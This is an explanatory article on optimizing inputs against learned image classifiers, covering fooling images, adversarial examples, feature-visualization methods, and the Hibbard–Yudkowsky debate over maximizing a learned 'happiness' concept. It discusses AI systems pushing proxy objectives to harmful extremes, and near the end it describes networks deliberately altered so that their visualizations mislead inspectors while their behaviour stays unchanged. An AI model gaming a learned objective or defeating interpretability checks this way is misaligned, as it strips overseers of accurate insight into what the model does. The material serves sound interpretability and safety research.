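# Optimizing inputs against learned concept classifiers: bizarre extremes, recognizable results, and what they suggest about learned values

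## What it means to optimize an input against a learned concept

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each category it has learned, such as "dog" or "teapot". People normally use one to find out what category a picture belongs to. In input optimization, a researcher instead chooses a category, holds the trained classifier fixed, and has a computer alter a picture step by step until its score for that category is as high as the search can make it. If the category is "dog", an ordinary classifier usually yields noise or a distorted pattern that nobody would label a dog. The result is often recognizable to a person, however, when the classifier has been trained to withstand small changes meant to fool it.

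Researchers use the technique to see what a network responds to and to find ways of fooling it. It is also relevant to an older question about machines and values. Suppose a machine learns a concept such as "happy person" from examples and then acts to bring about whatever fits the concept best. On one view, it is doing the same kind of search, but changing the world instead of a picture.

### Classifiers, scores and gradients

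A computer stores a colour picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the brightness of red, green and blue. Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, starts with a function $f(x, W)$ that takes a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, and outputs ten numbers, one for each of ten classes. Here $x$ is the picture and $W$ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Large networks have far more weights and a more complicated $f$, but they also turn a picture's numbers into one number per class. A concept classifier is any learned function that scores how well an input fits a concept, whether the input is a photograph, a sentence or a description of a future situation.

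The numbers that come out are class scores, also known as logits. Write $s_c(x)$ for the score of class $c$ on input $x$. A score has no unit, and a dog score of 5 means little until one knows how the other classes did. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{s_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{s_k(x)}}$$

If "dog" and "cat" are the only classes, a dog score of 5 and a cat score of 3 give a probability of about 88% for "dog". Scores of 25 and 23 give the same 88%, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores.

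Training and input optimization both use backpropagation to compute gradients. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that can change, and each slope is the rate at which the score would rise if that number increased slightly. Training adjusts the weights and leaves the pictures fixed, while input optimization adjusts the picture and leaves the weights fixed, so its slopes are those of the score with respect to each pixel value. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) made this comparison when applying input optimization to a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Earlier researchers had tried input optimization on networks that learned without labels.

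The simplest classifier scores a picture with a weighted sum of its pixel values, $s_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, so its input gradient is $w$ for every picture. If pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, the highest-scoring picture has a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative. Only pixels with a weight of exactly zero can take values in between, though photographs consist mostly of such values. Deep networks are not linear, but Simonyan and colleagues point out that a linear function approximates them close to any given picture. That approximation changes as the picture changes, so a search has to take a small step, recompute the gradient, and step again.

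### The search and the choices that decide its result

In general form the search is

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X} s_c(x)$$

which means: of all the inputs in an allowed set $X$, find the one with the highest score for class $c$. No computer can try every picture, so in practice the search climbs. It starts somewhere, moves a little way along the input gradient, returns to the nearest allowed picture if the step has left the set, and repeats. What it reaches is a local peak, from which no small step leads higher. There may be better peaks elsewhere. Talk of "the top-scoring input" nearly always refers to the best input that some particular search found.

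The result depends on the score being raised, the starting point, the size of the permitted change, and any preference for natural-looking pictures.

Simonyan and colleagues raised the raw class score and left the probability alone. Their reason was that a search can raise the probability of "dog" by pushing down the scores of all the other classes, without adding anything doglike. They tried it, and the pictures were less distinct. The gradient of the log-probability makes the reason visible:

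$$\nabla \ln p_c = \nabla s_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla s_k$$

The first term adds evidence for the class, and the second removes evidence for whichever classes currently look likely. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) deliberately optimizes the log-probability, to collect samples of the inputs that a network assigns to a class. The target can also be something other than a class. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on interpreting networks, lists single neurons, groups of neurons and whole layers as alternatives. Optimizing an input for any of these targets, including a class, is called activation maximization.

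The starting point matters because the search climbs the nearest slope. Simonyan and colleagues started from an input of zeros, which amounted to the average training picture because they had subtracted that average from their data. The 2026 work starts from noise, drawing each pixel value at random between 0 and 1. The search can also start from a photograph of something else. If it then raises the score of a wrong class while changing the photograph so little that people see no relevant difference, the result is an adversarial example.

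There is more than one way to measure how much an input has changed. A common size for image inputs is 224 by 224 pixels, which with three colours makes 150,528 numbers. The L2 distance between two such lists of numbers is the straight-line distance extended to many dimensions, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity distance is the size of the largest change to any single number, however many others change. A perturbation budget, usually written as epsilon, is an upper limit on one of these distances.

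The two measures permit very different changes. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and an L2 budget of 3, a search can turn three black pixels white, since that changes nine numbers by 1 each and the square root of nine is three. Or it can change every number in the picture by about 0.008, which is roughly two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. An L-infinity budget of eight such steps rules out the three white pixels but lets all 150,528 numbers move by eight steps at once, a change with an L2 size of about 12. Neither measure follows human perception closely. Shifting a detailed photograph one pixel to the left leaves it looking the same, yet the change can be large by either measure.

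Searches that start from noise or a blank image usually have no budget of this kind. The allowed set may then be every image with valid pixel values, as in the 2026 work, which clips values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Most researchers who want pictures for people to look at add an image prior, which is anything that steers the search toward natural-looking images. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted a penalty, $\lambda \lVert x \rVert_2^2$, which grows with the overall size of the pixel values. Other methods penalize sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, shift and rotate the picture between steps, or generate the picture with a second network trained to produce realistic images.

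A prior makes the results harder to interpret as evidence about the classifier. If a search with a strong prior returns a convincing dog, the prior is partly responsible, and measuring its contribution requires a comparison without it. In the limiting case, the search allows only real photographs and picks the one with the highest score. The result will look natural, but as *Learned Features* observes, if the highest-scoring photographs all show a dog with a tennis ball, nobody can tell whether the network responds to the dog, the ball or both.

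### Why the question matters for values

*Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) proposed building a machine's values out of a learned concept well before deep learning. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, distrusted fixed laws for robots because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine could find loopholes in them, as a lawyer would. He wanted machines to love people instead. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the machine had been doing. In present terms, he proposed to train a concept classifier for happiness and make its output the goal. He did see one danger in maximizing a single number, which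 was that a machine rewarded for average happiness might come to favour the deaths of unhappy people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) used the proposal as an example of technical failure in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He asked whether such a network would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human face, and if so, whether a superintelligence with those values might cover the galaxy in "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard (2006) had already answered a draft of the chapter in *Reply to AIRisk*. He thought the scenario contradicted itself because it needs a machine intelligent enough to take over the galaxy but not to tell a smiley face from a person. He added that even simple networks can learn the difference.

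Hibbard is right that a capable machine could tell a smile from a molecular smiley face. Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* that the difficulty is deciding which of them belongs under "smile". Any program can detect that two pictures differ, but the training examples may not settle how to classify them. If the examples are smiles, frowns, cats, boats and cars, a rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles fits them perfectly, and so does a rule that excludes them. There are $2^{65536}$ possible black-and-white pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, so there are $2^{2^{65536}}$ ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Which rule a machine learns depends on how it generalizes.

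The counting argument proves that the examples alone do not determine the concept, but not that any actual learning method will learn a bad rule. Every method favours some rules over others, and whether it favours the ones people have in mind has to be tested by experiment.

Yudkowsky's second objection applies even if the learning goes perfectly and the classifier labels every human facial expression as Hibbard would. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is powerful enough, it can fix human faces in a permanent smile and mass-produce them. The classifier correctly counts these as smiles, but the happiness that smiles stood for is missing.

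Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, names the general pattern in which the highest-scoring way to satisfy a goal tends to be an extreme case that the goal's author would not accept. The smiley faces are tiny because a machine maximizing their number has to make each one as small as possible. Maximization leads to the extreme case, whereas if "smile" were merely vague, a machine might pick anything the word could cover, and would often pick something ordinary. The entry presents the problem as a hypothesis about advanced systems, and predicts that simple repairs will fail because the search moves on to the next extreme. For instance, a machine told that four buckets of water in a cauldron are enough may still flood the workshop to raise its certainty of having four buckets from 99.9% to 99.99%.

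Part of the pattern is mathematical. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, wrote that a system optimizing a function of $n$ variables, when the objective depends on only $k$ of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result can be very bad.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of this. In their model, every attribute of the world uses up limited resources, and the agent's objective leaves out at least one attribute. If the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so the optimization would not have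 converged yet. Their example is a website that recommends content. People care about its advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four values can add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the highest possible total of the four values is 20, with each at 5. An agent that maximizes only revenue and engagement quality brings those two to about 7.1 and the others to zero, for a total of about 14.

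But an extreme result isn't necessarily harmful. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth works through a case with two goods, happiness and beauty, where the agent maximizes happiness alone. Beauty falls to zero and total value ends at about 4.25, which is a loss for a world that began with 3 of each good and a slight gain for one that began with 2 of each. Harm depends on how much the omitted good contributed at the start and on how low it can go.

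These models also assume that someone wrote the objective down and left things out. With a learned concept such as a dog classifier, nobody chose which variables the score would depend on, and it may respond to all 150,528 numbers in the picture. Optimization can still produce extremes, as it did when it drove every pixel to black or white for the linear classifier. But the theorem about omitted attributes does not establish what a deep network's highest-scoring picture will look like, and people have argued about which image a network that had learned faces would score as most face-like.

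With pictures, anyone can search for the input that scores highest on a learned concept and see directly whether it is a good instance of that concept.

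## Raising a class score with no other constraint

The simplest search allows any valid picture and does not favour natural-looking ones. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* starts this search from random pixels and changes them in small steps towards a chosen class, such as "cat", until the network's probability for that class passes 90%.

One network in the 2026 work sorts 32-by-32-pixel photographs into ten classes and gets 94.78% of test photographs right. The loop ended with a picture that this network labels a cat with over 90% confidence, but that still looks like static to a person. Two random pictures of this size are typically about 23 apart in L2 distance, and for ordinary networks the loop finished within a small fraction of that distance from its starting picture.

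The search started from static and barely changed it, so the result was bound to look like static, and it mainly shows how easily static is classified as a cat. The same work's test on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, is more informative. CLIP scores a picture and a caption by their similarity, with 1 as a perfect match. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 against a plain caption such as "an image of a cat", and random noise scores about 0.25. For "a photo of a bedroom", the search found pictures that scored above 0.6, about twice the typical score of a real photograph, but still looked like noise. It also got above 0.6 for a caption of random keystrokes.

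### From activation maximization to fooling images

The earliest results showed little sign of this. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced activation maximization and tried it on units inside small networks trained without labels on handwritten digits or small patches of natural images. They started from random pixels and followed the gradient until the unit's activation stopped rising. After every step they rescaled the image to the average magnitude of a training example, so that larger pixel values alone could not raise the activation. Most of the nine random starts they tried led to roughly the same pattern, and the patterns looked like parts of images.

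Simonyan and colleagues raised the class scores of a large photograph classifier and also got pictures with recognizable pieces, such as dog faces and cup handles. But they subtracted a penalty for large pixel values from the score, and they did not report how confidently the network classified the resulting pictures.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, repeated the experiment, this time maximizing the class probability with no penalty. They started from the average training photograph plus a little noise and adjusted it until the network's confidence reached 99.99%. The resulting pictures were mostly unrecognizable, which can't be explained by a noisy start because the initial image was smooth.

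Most of their paper uses a different kind of search, an evolutionary one that needs no gradient. The computer keeps the highest-scoring picture found so far for each class. It repeatedly picks one of these at random, alters it at random, and uses the network to score the new version. If the new picture scores higher than the stored picture for any class, it replaces that picture. Nguyen and colleagues encoded the pictures in two ways. In one, every pixel could change independently. In the other, a small formula computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. People had already used such formulas to breed recognizable pictures on a website, and the researchers had hoped their search would produce recognizable pictures too.

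They called the results fooling images. On a network that reads handwritten digits, both methods reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with pictures that looked nothing like digits. AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool. With independent pixels, the median confidence was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 classes reached 99%. With formulas, it was 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on real photographs and 86.7% on those it classified correctly.

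Some of the unrecognizable pictures still had features of their class. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. People who knew the label could often see where it came from. Some of these features also led other networks to the same label. A second network with the same design and training but different random starting weights gave the pictures the same label about 64% of the time, though both networks were at least 99% confident on only 6% of the pictures.

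The digit reader classified more than 99% of real test digits correctly, so these results are not evidence that the networks misjudge natural images. A camera is very unlikely to produce a fooling image by accident, but such images matter when something is searching for high scores.

### Where the fine patterns come from

Pictures made by plain gradient ascent tend to be full of high-frequency patterns, such as speckle and fine stripes, in which brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, counted these patterns among the "hacks" that raise an activation, along with extreme pixel values and copies of common motifs with no overall structure. According to *Feature Visualization* (2017), an important cause is the way networks reduce a picture's resolution as they process it.

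A convolution slides a small grid of weights over the picture and computes a weighted sum at each stop. With a stride of 2, it moves two pixels at a time. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) works through an example with a picture of 16 by 16 identical pixels and this grid:

$$k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the search raises the sum of all the outputs. Each pixel falls under exactly one of the four weights, so in every block of two by two pixels, three have a slope of 1 and the fourth has a slope of −1. One step up the gradient brightens the three and darkens the fourth, which produces a regular grid of dots on a blank picture. With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the edges would fall under all four weights in turn, so those pixels would all have a slope of 2 and brighten equally.

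Real networks contain more extreme cases. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has convolutions that use only every other position, both horizontally and vertically. Three-quarters of the positions therefore receive no gradient through such a layer. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, sends the whole gradient to the position that held that value, while average pooling divides it evenly across the neighbourhood.

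Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured the effect layer by layer in a ResNet-50. The high-frequency content of the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step and was clearly lower with average pooling. They found a similar trend in an untrained ResNet-50, so some of the speckle comes from the network's architecture rather than from what it has learned.

The gradient's checkerboards help to explain the texture of the pictures that ascent produces, but not why a network gives such pictures high scores, and *Feature Visualization* doesn't present them as the full explanation. The version of CLIP that classified noise as a bedroom has no max-pooling layers, although it does cut pictures into fixed square patches. A plain class score also doesn't reward pixels for matching their neighbours, as they nearly always do in photographs. And the evolved fooling images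 were made without gradients.

### Scores far from the training data

Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation for the high scores was that these networks learn only to separate classes. Such a network estimates the probability of each label given a picture, $p(y \mid x)$, but not $p(x)$, how likely the picture is to occur at all. It is trained to put photographs of cats and dogs on opposite sides of a boundary. The boundary extends into regions with no photographs, and the network labels everything on the cat side a cat, however strange it is. Pictures deep inside the cat region can get more confident labels than photographs of real cats, which may lie closer to the boundary.

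Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a version of this for a large family of networks. A ReLU is a unit that replaces negative numbers with zero, and a network built from such units is a patchwork of linear functions. The space of inputs divides into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Now take a picture $x$ and multiply all its values by a growing number $\alpha$. The picture moves outward in a straight line, and because the regions are finite in number and convex, it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on the score of class $k$ is

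$$s_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \, (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are that region's weights and constant. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls ahead of the others in proportion to $\alpha$, and its probability approaches 1. This holds for almost every starting picture, as long as no two classes have identical weights in the outer regions.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to pictures, because pixel values can't exceed 1. Hein and colleagues tested how much that matters. They multiplied random noise by larger and larger factors until a network trained on ten classes of small photographs was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. At that factor, about seven in eight values are too large for a valid picture. Yet when they reduced those values to 1, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the pictures.

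Their next experiment shows that a network's accuracy on photographs doesn't determine how it scores noise. They trained one network in the usual way and another on an equal mixture of photographs and blurred noise. They taught the second network to spread its probability evenly over the ten classes for the noise and for the nearby variations that raised its confidence most. The two networks had similar error rates on real photographs, 8.87% and 8.44%. The researchers then started from fresh blurred noise and searched for nearby pictures that would raise each network's confidence, changing each pixel value by up to 0.3. The ordinary network's average confidence reached 100%, while the other's stayed at 11.2%, close to the 10% it would have if it spread its probability evenly.

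Ordinary training neither requires nor prevents high confidence on noise, but in practice networks trained this way show it. It is less clear whether extra examples can fix this in general. Nguyen and colleagues retrained their digit reader with fooling images as an eleventh class, evolved new ones against it, and repeated this until they had trained fifteen networks. The last one still gave new fooling images a median confidence of 99.15%. Retraining worked better on AlexNet, where one round lowered the median from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also classified 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from the breeding website as fooling images. It had learned to detect the style of picture that the formulas produce, which is narrower than learning to tell which images don't show a starfish.

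### Logits keep rising and probabilities run out

What the search finds at the top also depends on whether it raises a logit or a probability. Suppose a network has two classes, "dog" and "cat", and every patch of a certain furry texture adds 3 to the dog score and 1 to the cat score. If nothing else affects the scores, a picture with more and more patches does this:

| Patches | Dog score | Cat score | Probability of "dog" |
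|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 88.1% |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 98.2% |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 99.995% |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 99.9999998% |

Each added patch of fur raises the dog score by 3 as long as there is room for it, so a picture packed with fur outscores a picture of one dog. The image with the highest logit falls outside the human concept of a dog, even though every patch is real evidence for "dog". More contrast can also raise the score, because multiplying an image's pixel values multiplies the scores of a linear classifier with no constant term, until the pixel values reach their limits.

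The second patch raises the probability by ten percentage points, but patches after the fifth add almost nothing. The gradient shrinks too. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the gap between the two scores is one minus the probability, which is 0.12 after one patch and less than 0.00005 after five. At ten patches, a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds the probability to exactly 1. Pictures with ten, eleven and twenty patches then all score the same, so the search can't raise the probability by adding more.

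When Nguyen and colleagues removed extra copies of a repeated element from their evolved pictures by hand, the network's confidence often fell slightly. They took this as a sign that networks learn local features more than the overall structure of objects. The same researchers were later more cautious in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019). They note that a search that changes pixels one by one can easily add another piece of shiny green skin but has trouble composing a single whole bell pepper. The scattered pieces may therefore be due to the search, and the network may have learned more about peppers than the pictures show.

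Neither the logit nor the probability isolates the concept. In the table, the cat score rises along with the dog score. Similarly, according to Nguyen and colleagues' 2019 survey, raising the logit for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to raise the logit for "impala" too, sometimes by more. Maximizing the probability avoids this problem, but it can succeed by removing evidence for the rival class. For example, a texture that added 1 to the dog score and took 2 from the cat score would widen the gap by 3. Fur widens the gap by only 2, though it adds three times as much to the dog score. *Feature Visualization* reports, as Simonyan and colleagues do, that logits give better-looking pictures, but suggests that the reason may simply be that it is harder to optimize through the softmax.

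Because the probability levels off, a great many pictures get nearly the same top score. In the 2026 work, pictures that the standard network confidently assigned to one class varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about ten for real photographs of one class. Much of that spread comes from the random starting points, but the network remained confident across nearly all of it. Recognizable pictures can score highly too. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) got noise-like patterns when they optimized pixels directly against CLIP, and coherent pictures from the same kind of model when they added an image prior.

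## Constraining the search: DeepDream and feature visualization

Ordinary networks can also produce pictures that people recognize, if the search is constrained. In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from random noise and adjusted it to raise a network's score for "banana". This worked badly on its own, but much better once they required the picture to have statistics like those of a photograph, such as correlated neighbouring pixels.

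When Google researchers used DeepDream to generate pictures of dumbbells, the dumbbells came with muscular arms attached. The researchers guessed that the network had never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They had constrained the search by requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated, which contains no information about arms, so the arms must have come from what the network had learned. In any constrained search, whatever the constraint could not have supplied came from the network.

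### DeepDream

The post also described a search with no target class, which became known as DeepDream after the three released their code in *DeepDream* (2015). It starts from a photograph. The user picks a layer of the network, and the search changes the photograph to strengthen whatever that layer already detects. *Feature Visualization* gives the quantity it raises as the sum of the squared activations in the layer. If $a_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$, the objective and its gradient are

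$$L(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)^2, \qquad \nabla L = 2 \sum_i a_i \nabla a_i$$

Each unit's slope is multiplied by its current activation, so a unit at 5 has five times the weight of a unit at 1. Suppose a cloud looks slightly like a bird and a bird-detecting unit is weakly active. The first step makes the cloud a little more birdlike, which raises the unit's activation and gives it more weight in the next step. After enough steps, a detailed bird appears in the sky. Lower layers produce strokes and simple ornaments, while higher layers produce whole objects. Mordvintsev and colleagues used a network trained mostly on pictures of animals, and it filled a cloudy sky with animals, including a cross between a pig and a snail.

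*Feature Visualization* credits the same researchers with introducing small random shifts of the image and running the search at several image sizes. A unit in these networks responds to a window of a fixed number of pixels. In a shrunken photograph, that window covers much of the scene, so the search draws large shapes. When the search continues on an enlarged picture, the same units produce smaller shapes. The researchers also ran the method repeatedly on its own output, zooming in slightly after each round, and got an endless series of new scenes, even when they started from pure noise. They described those scenes as purely the product of the network, which is slightly overstated, since the zooming and the choice of layer also shaped them.

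### Penalties, shifts and a change of coordinates

By 2017 researchers had tried many constraints. *Feature Visualization* arranges them by strength, on a scale from an unconstrained search to a search through real photographs.

The weakest kind of constraint penalizes fine patterns directly. One version adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels and subtracts the total from the score. In a picture of 10 by 10 pixels, a black-and-white checkerboard has 180 neighbouring pairs that differ by 1, for a penalty of 180. A picture that is black on the left and white on the right has ten such pairs and a penalty of 10. A picture that fades evenly from black to white has a penalty of about 1.1. The penalty suppresses speckle, but it also favours blurred edges over sharp ones, and real objects have sharp edges. Blurring the picture after every step has the same drawback. A bilateral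 filter, which smooths flat areas and mostly spares the edges, reduces the problem somewhat.

Random transformations work differently. Before each step the computer shifts, rotates or rescales the picture slightly, so that the search raises the average score over many versions:

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[ s_c(\tau(x)) \right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a random transformation, which helps prevent patterns like the grid of dots that the stride-2 convolution made from a blank picture. In that example, a pixel's slope was 1 or −1 depending on which weight it fell under. If the picture shifts at random, each pixel spends a quarter of the time under each of the four weights, so its average slope is $(1 + 1 + 1 - 1)/4 = 0.5$. All the pixels then brighten equally and the dots disappear. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps for most of its pictures. At each step, it shifted the picture by up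 to 16 pixels, changed its size by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

The third device changes the coordinates in which the search moves. Any picture can be written as a sum of waves, called its Fourier representation, from broad ones that span the image to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. In photographs the broad waves are much stronger. The method controls each wave with a number and scales these numbers so that a typical photograph has about equal energy in all of them. It also separates the colours so that they vary independently. If a wave's typical strength is $w$, raising its number by one changes the wave by $w$. The slope with respect to that number is also proportional to $w$, so a plain gradient step changes the wave in proportion to $w^2$. A wave that is typically a tenth as strong therefore changes a hundredth as much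 for the same slope in the original picture.

Unlike a penalty, new coordinates leave every picture's score unchanged and rule no picture out. They only change which peak the search is likely to reach and how fast. *Feature Visualization* reports fewer fine patterns with them, even without any other constraint, but leaves open whether the search reached a different peak or the same one sooner.

The strongest of these constraints is to have a second trained network generate the picture. The search adjusts this generator's input instead of the pixels, so it can only find images the generator can produce. The results look the most like photographs, but the generator also learned from photographs, so if the classifier responded to only part of a dog, the generator may add the legs and a lawn.

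### The prior as a second score

Bayes' rule gives a common account of these methods. For a class $c$ and a picture $x$,

$$\ln p(x \mid c) = \ln p(c \mid x) + \ln p(x) - \ln p(c)$$

The last term is the same for every picture, so maximizing $\ln p(c \mid x) + \ln p(x)$ finds the picture that is most probable given the class. Without the $\ln p(x)$ term, the search finds the picture whose label is most certain, however unlikely the picture itself is.

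If AlexNet labels a fooling image with 99% confidence and a photograph with 60%, the first term favors the fooling image by $\ln(0.99/0.60)$, or about 0.5. The photograph still has the higher sum if it is more than 1.65 times as probable under $p(x)$, and any reasonable model of photographs would put the ratio far higher. The first term can never exceed zero, and a rise in confidence from 90% to 100% adds only 0.105 to it. The second term depends on all 150,528 numbers in a picture and can easily differ by thousands between static and a photograph, so a good prior almost entirely determines which of the confidently labeled pictures scores highest.

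The prior doesn't explain every recognizable result, because most priors contain very little information about what objects look like. Simonyan and colleagues' penalty on large pixel values corresponds to a model in which every pixel varies independently around the average. (The formula fits their search only loosely, because they raised the logit instead of the log-probability.) Under that model, the most probable picture is a blank, and a faint speckle is as probable as a faint dog if their pixel values differ from the average by the same overall amount. A smoothness penalty adds only that neighbouring pixels tend to match. Neither prior favours dogs over teapots, so if the picture contains a dog's face, the classifier supplied it. We can't conclude this when the prior is a trained generator, because the generator could have supplied the face.

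### Readable pictures score lower

Constraints that keep the pictures readable also lower their scores. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, measured this drop on a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts a picture into patches and combines information across all of them. Pictures made with the 2017 method reached a logit of 3.22. Without that method's random transformations, they reached 12.4 but looked less like photographs by both of the measures the researchers used.

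The 2017 method also stopped working well as networks grew. On the vision transformer, its pictures contained far more fine detail than photographs do, and Fel and colleagues report that no number of transformations fixed this. Their own method, MACO, treats a picture as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests lie). People recognize objects mainly by the phases. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over real photographs and lets the search change only the phases, so the search can't add extra fine detail however long it runs. Random cropping and added noise still constrained the search further. MACO's pictures reached a logit of 5.12 with both, 8.18 without cropping, and 11.7 with neither.

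They then tested whether the pictures helped people predict what would activate a unit. The 174 participants saw visualizations of a unit and two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and had to pick the copy that would activate the unit more. Those who saw MACO's pictures did better than those who saw the 2017 method's pictures. The 2017 group did not do significantly better than people who saw no visualizations.

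Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, found a further problem with the older methods on large networks. They gave the finished pictures back to the network that had guided the search, and it often assigned them to another class. They also had CLIP classify the pictures, as an outside judge. The percentages are the share assigned to the intended class:

| Network | Pictures | Same network | CLIP |
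|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2017 method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| | MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| | VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| | Real photographs | – | 69.1% |
| ViT-L-16 (a large vision transformer) | 2017 method | 25.3% | 1.7% |
| | MACO | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| | VITAL | 99.8% | 68.2% |
| | Real photographs | – | 64.8% |

VITAL does so well because it matches the network's responses to real photographs instead of maximizing a score. It records how strongly each channel in several layers responds across photographs of a class, then searches for a picture whose responses have the same distribution. If a stripe detector is active over a third of a typical zebra photograph, the search penalizes both a picture packed with stripes and one with none. In a study with 58 people, participants rated VITAL's pictures higher than those of the other methods and described them more accurately. The results are good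 evidence that a network's internal responses contain enough information to draw a zebra. But because real zebra photographs guide the search, the results provide almost no evidence about what the network would classify as a zebra if a search were free to push the score up.

Researchers still use the older constraints. *SALVE* (2025) penalizes large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels, and also applies random transformations. It uses these constraints to visualize features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split a layer's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) use one framework to produce both readable visualizations and adversarial examples for older networks and vision transformers.

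For vision transformers, researchers more often skip the search and look at the patches of real photographs where a feature is most active. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) shows that this can also mislead, because these networks mix information from the whole picture. One feature was most active around an open mouth, but it also depended on the eyes and nose of a roaring face.

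### From the peak to ordinary behaviour

Feature visualization is supposed to help people understand how a network handles ordinary pictures. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, argue that it doesn't do this reliably. They altered networks so that the visualizations were false while their behaviour on photographs stayed almost the same.

One alteration takes a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts. It adds a small classifier $E$, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for the kind of picture that appears during a visualization search. With a large constant $k$, the new output unit is

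$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max(0,\, F + kE - k)$$

For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so the first part is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During a visualization, $E$ is 0, so the second part is zero and $A$ equals $D$. The unit therefore detects feathers in photographs, but visualizing it produces a doughnut. The researchers used a variant of this circuit to make units display the *Mona Lisa*. When they altered every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier, its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

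The classifier $E$'s task is easy because the search starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. The researchers' other alteration needs no such classifier. They added filters to a layer of a ResNet-50. These filters stay inactive unless a unit's activation exceeds the levels that photographs produce. Visualizations usually drive units well past those levels, so the filters activate during the search and control its result. All 512 units in the layer then gave nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

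Researchers had to build these networks specially, so they prove only that such a thing is possible. Geirhos and colleagues next tested an unaltered Inception-V1, comparing how strongly the units in each layer responded to photographs of a class and to the visualization of that class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class typically score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the visualizations scored close to 0. In those layers, the response to an image made to maximize "cat" was no more like the response to a cat photograph than the response to a pizza photograph was. The similarity rose only in the last third, as expected when the search optimizes for the last layer. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since they respond to edges and textures, but it persisted into layers that respond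 to parts of objects.

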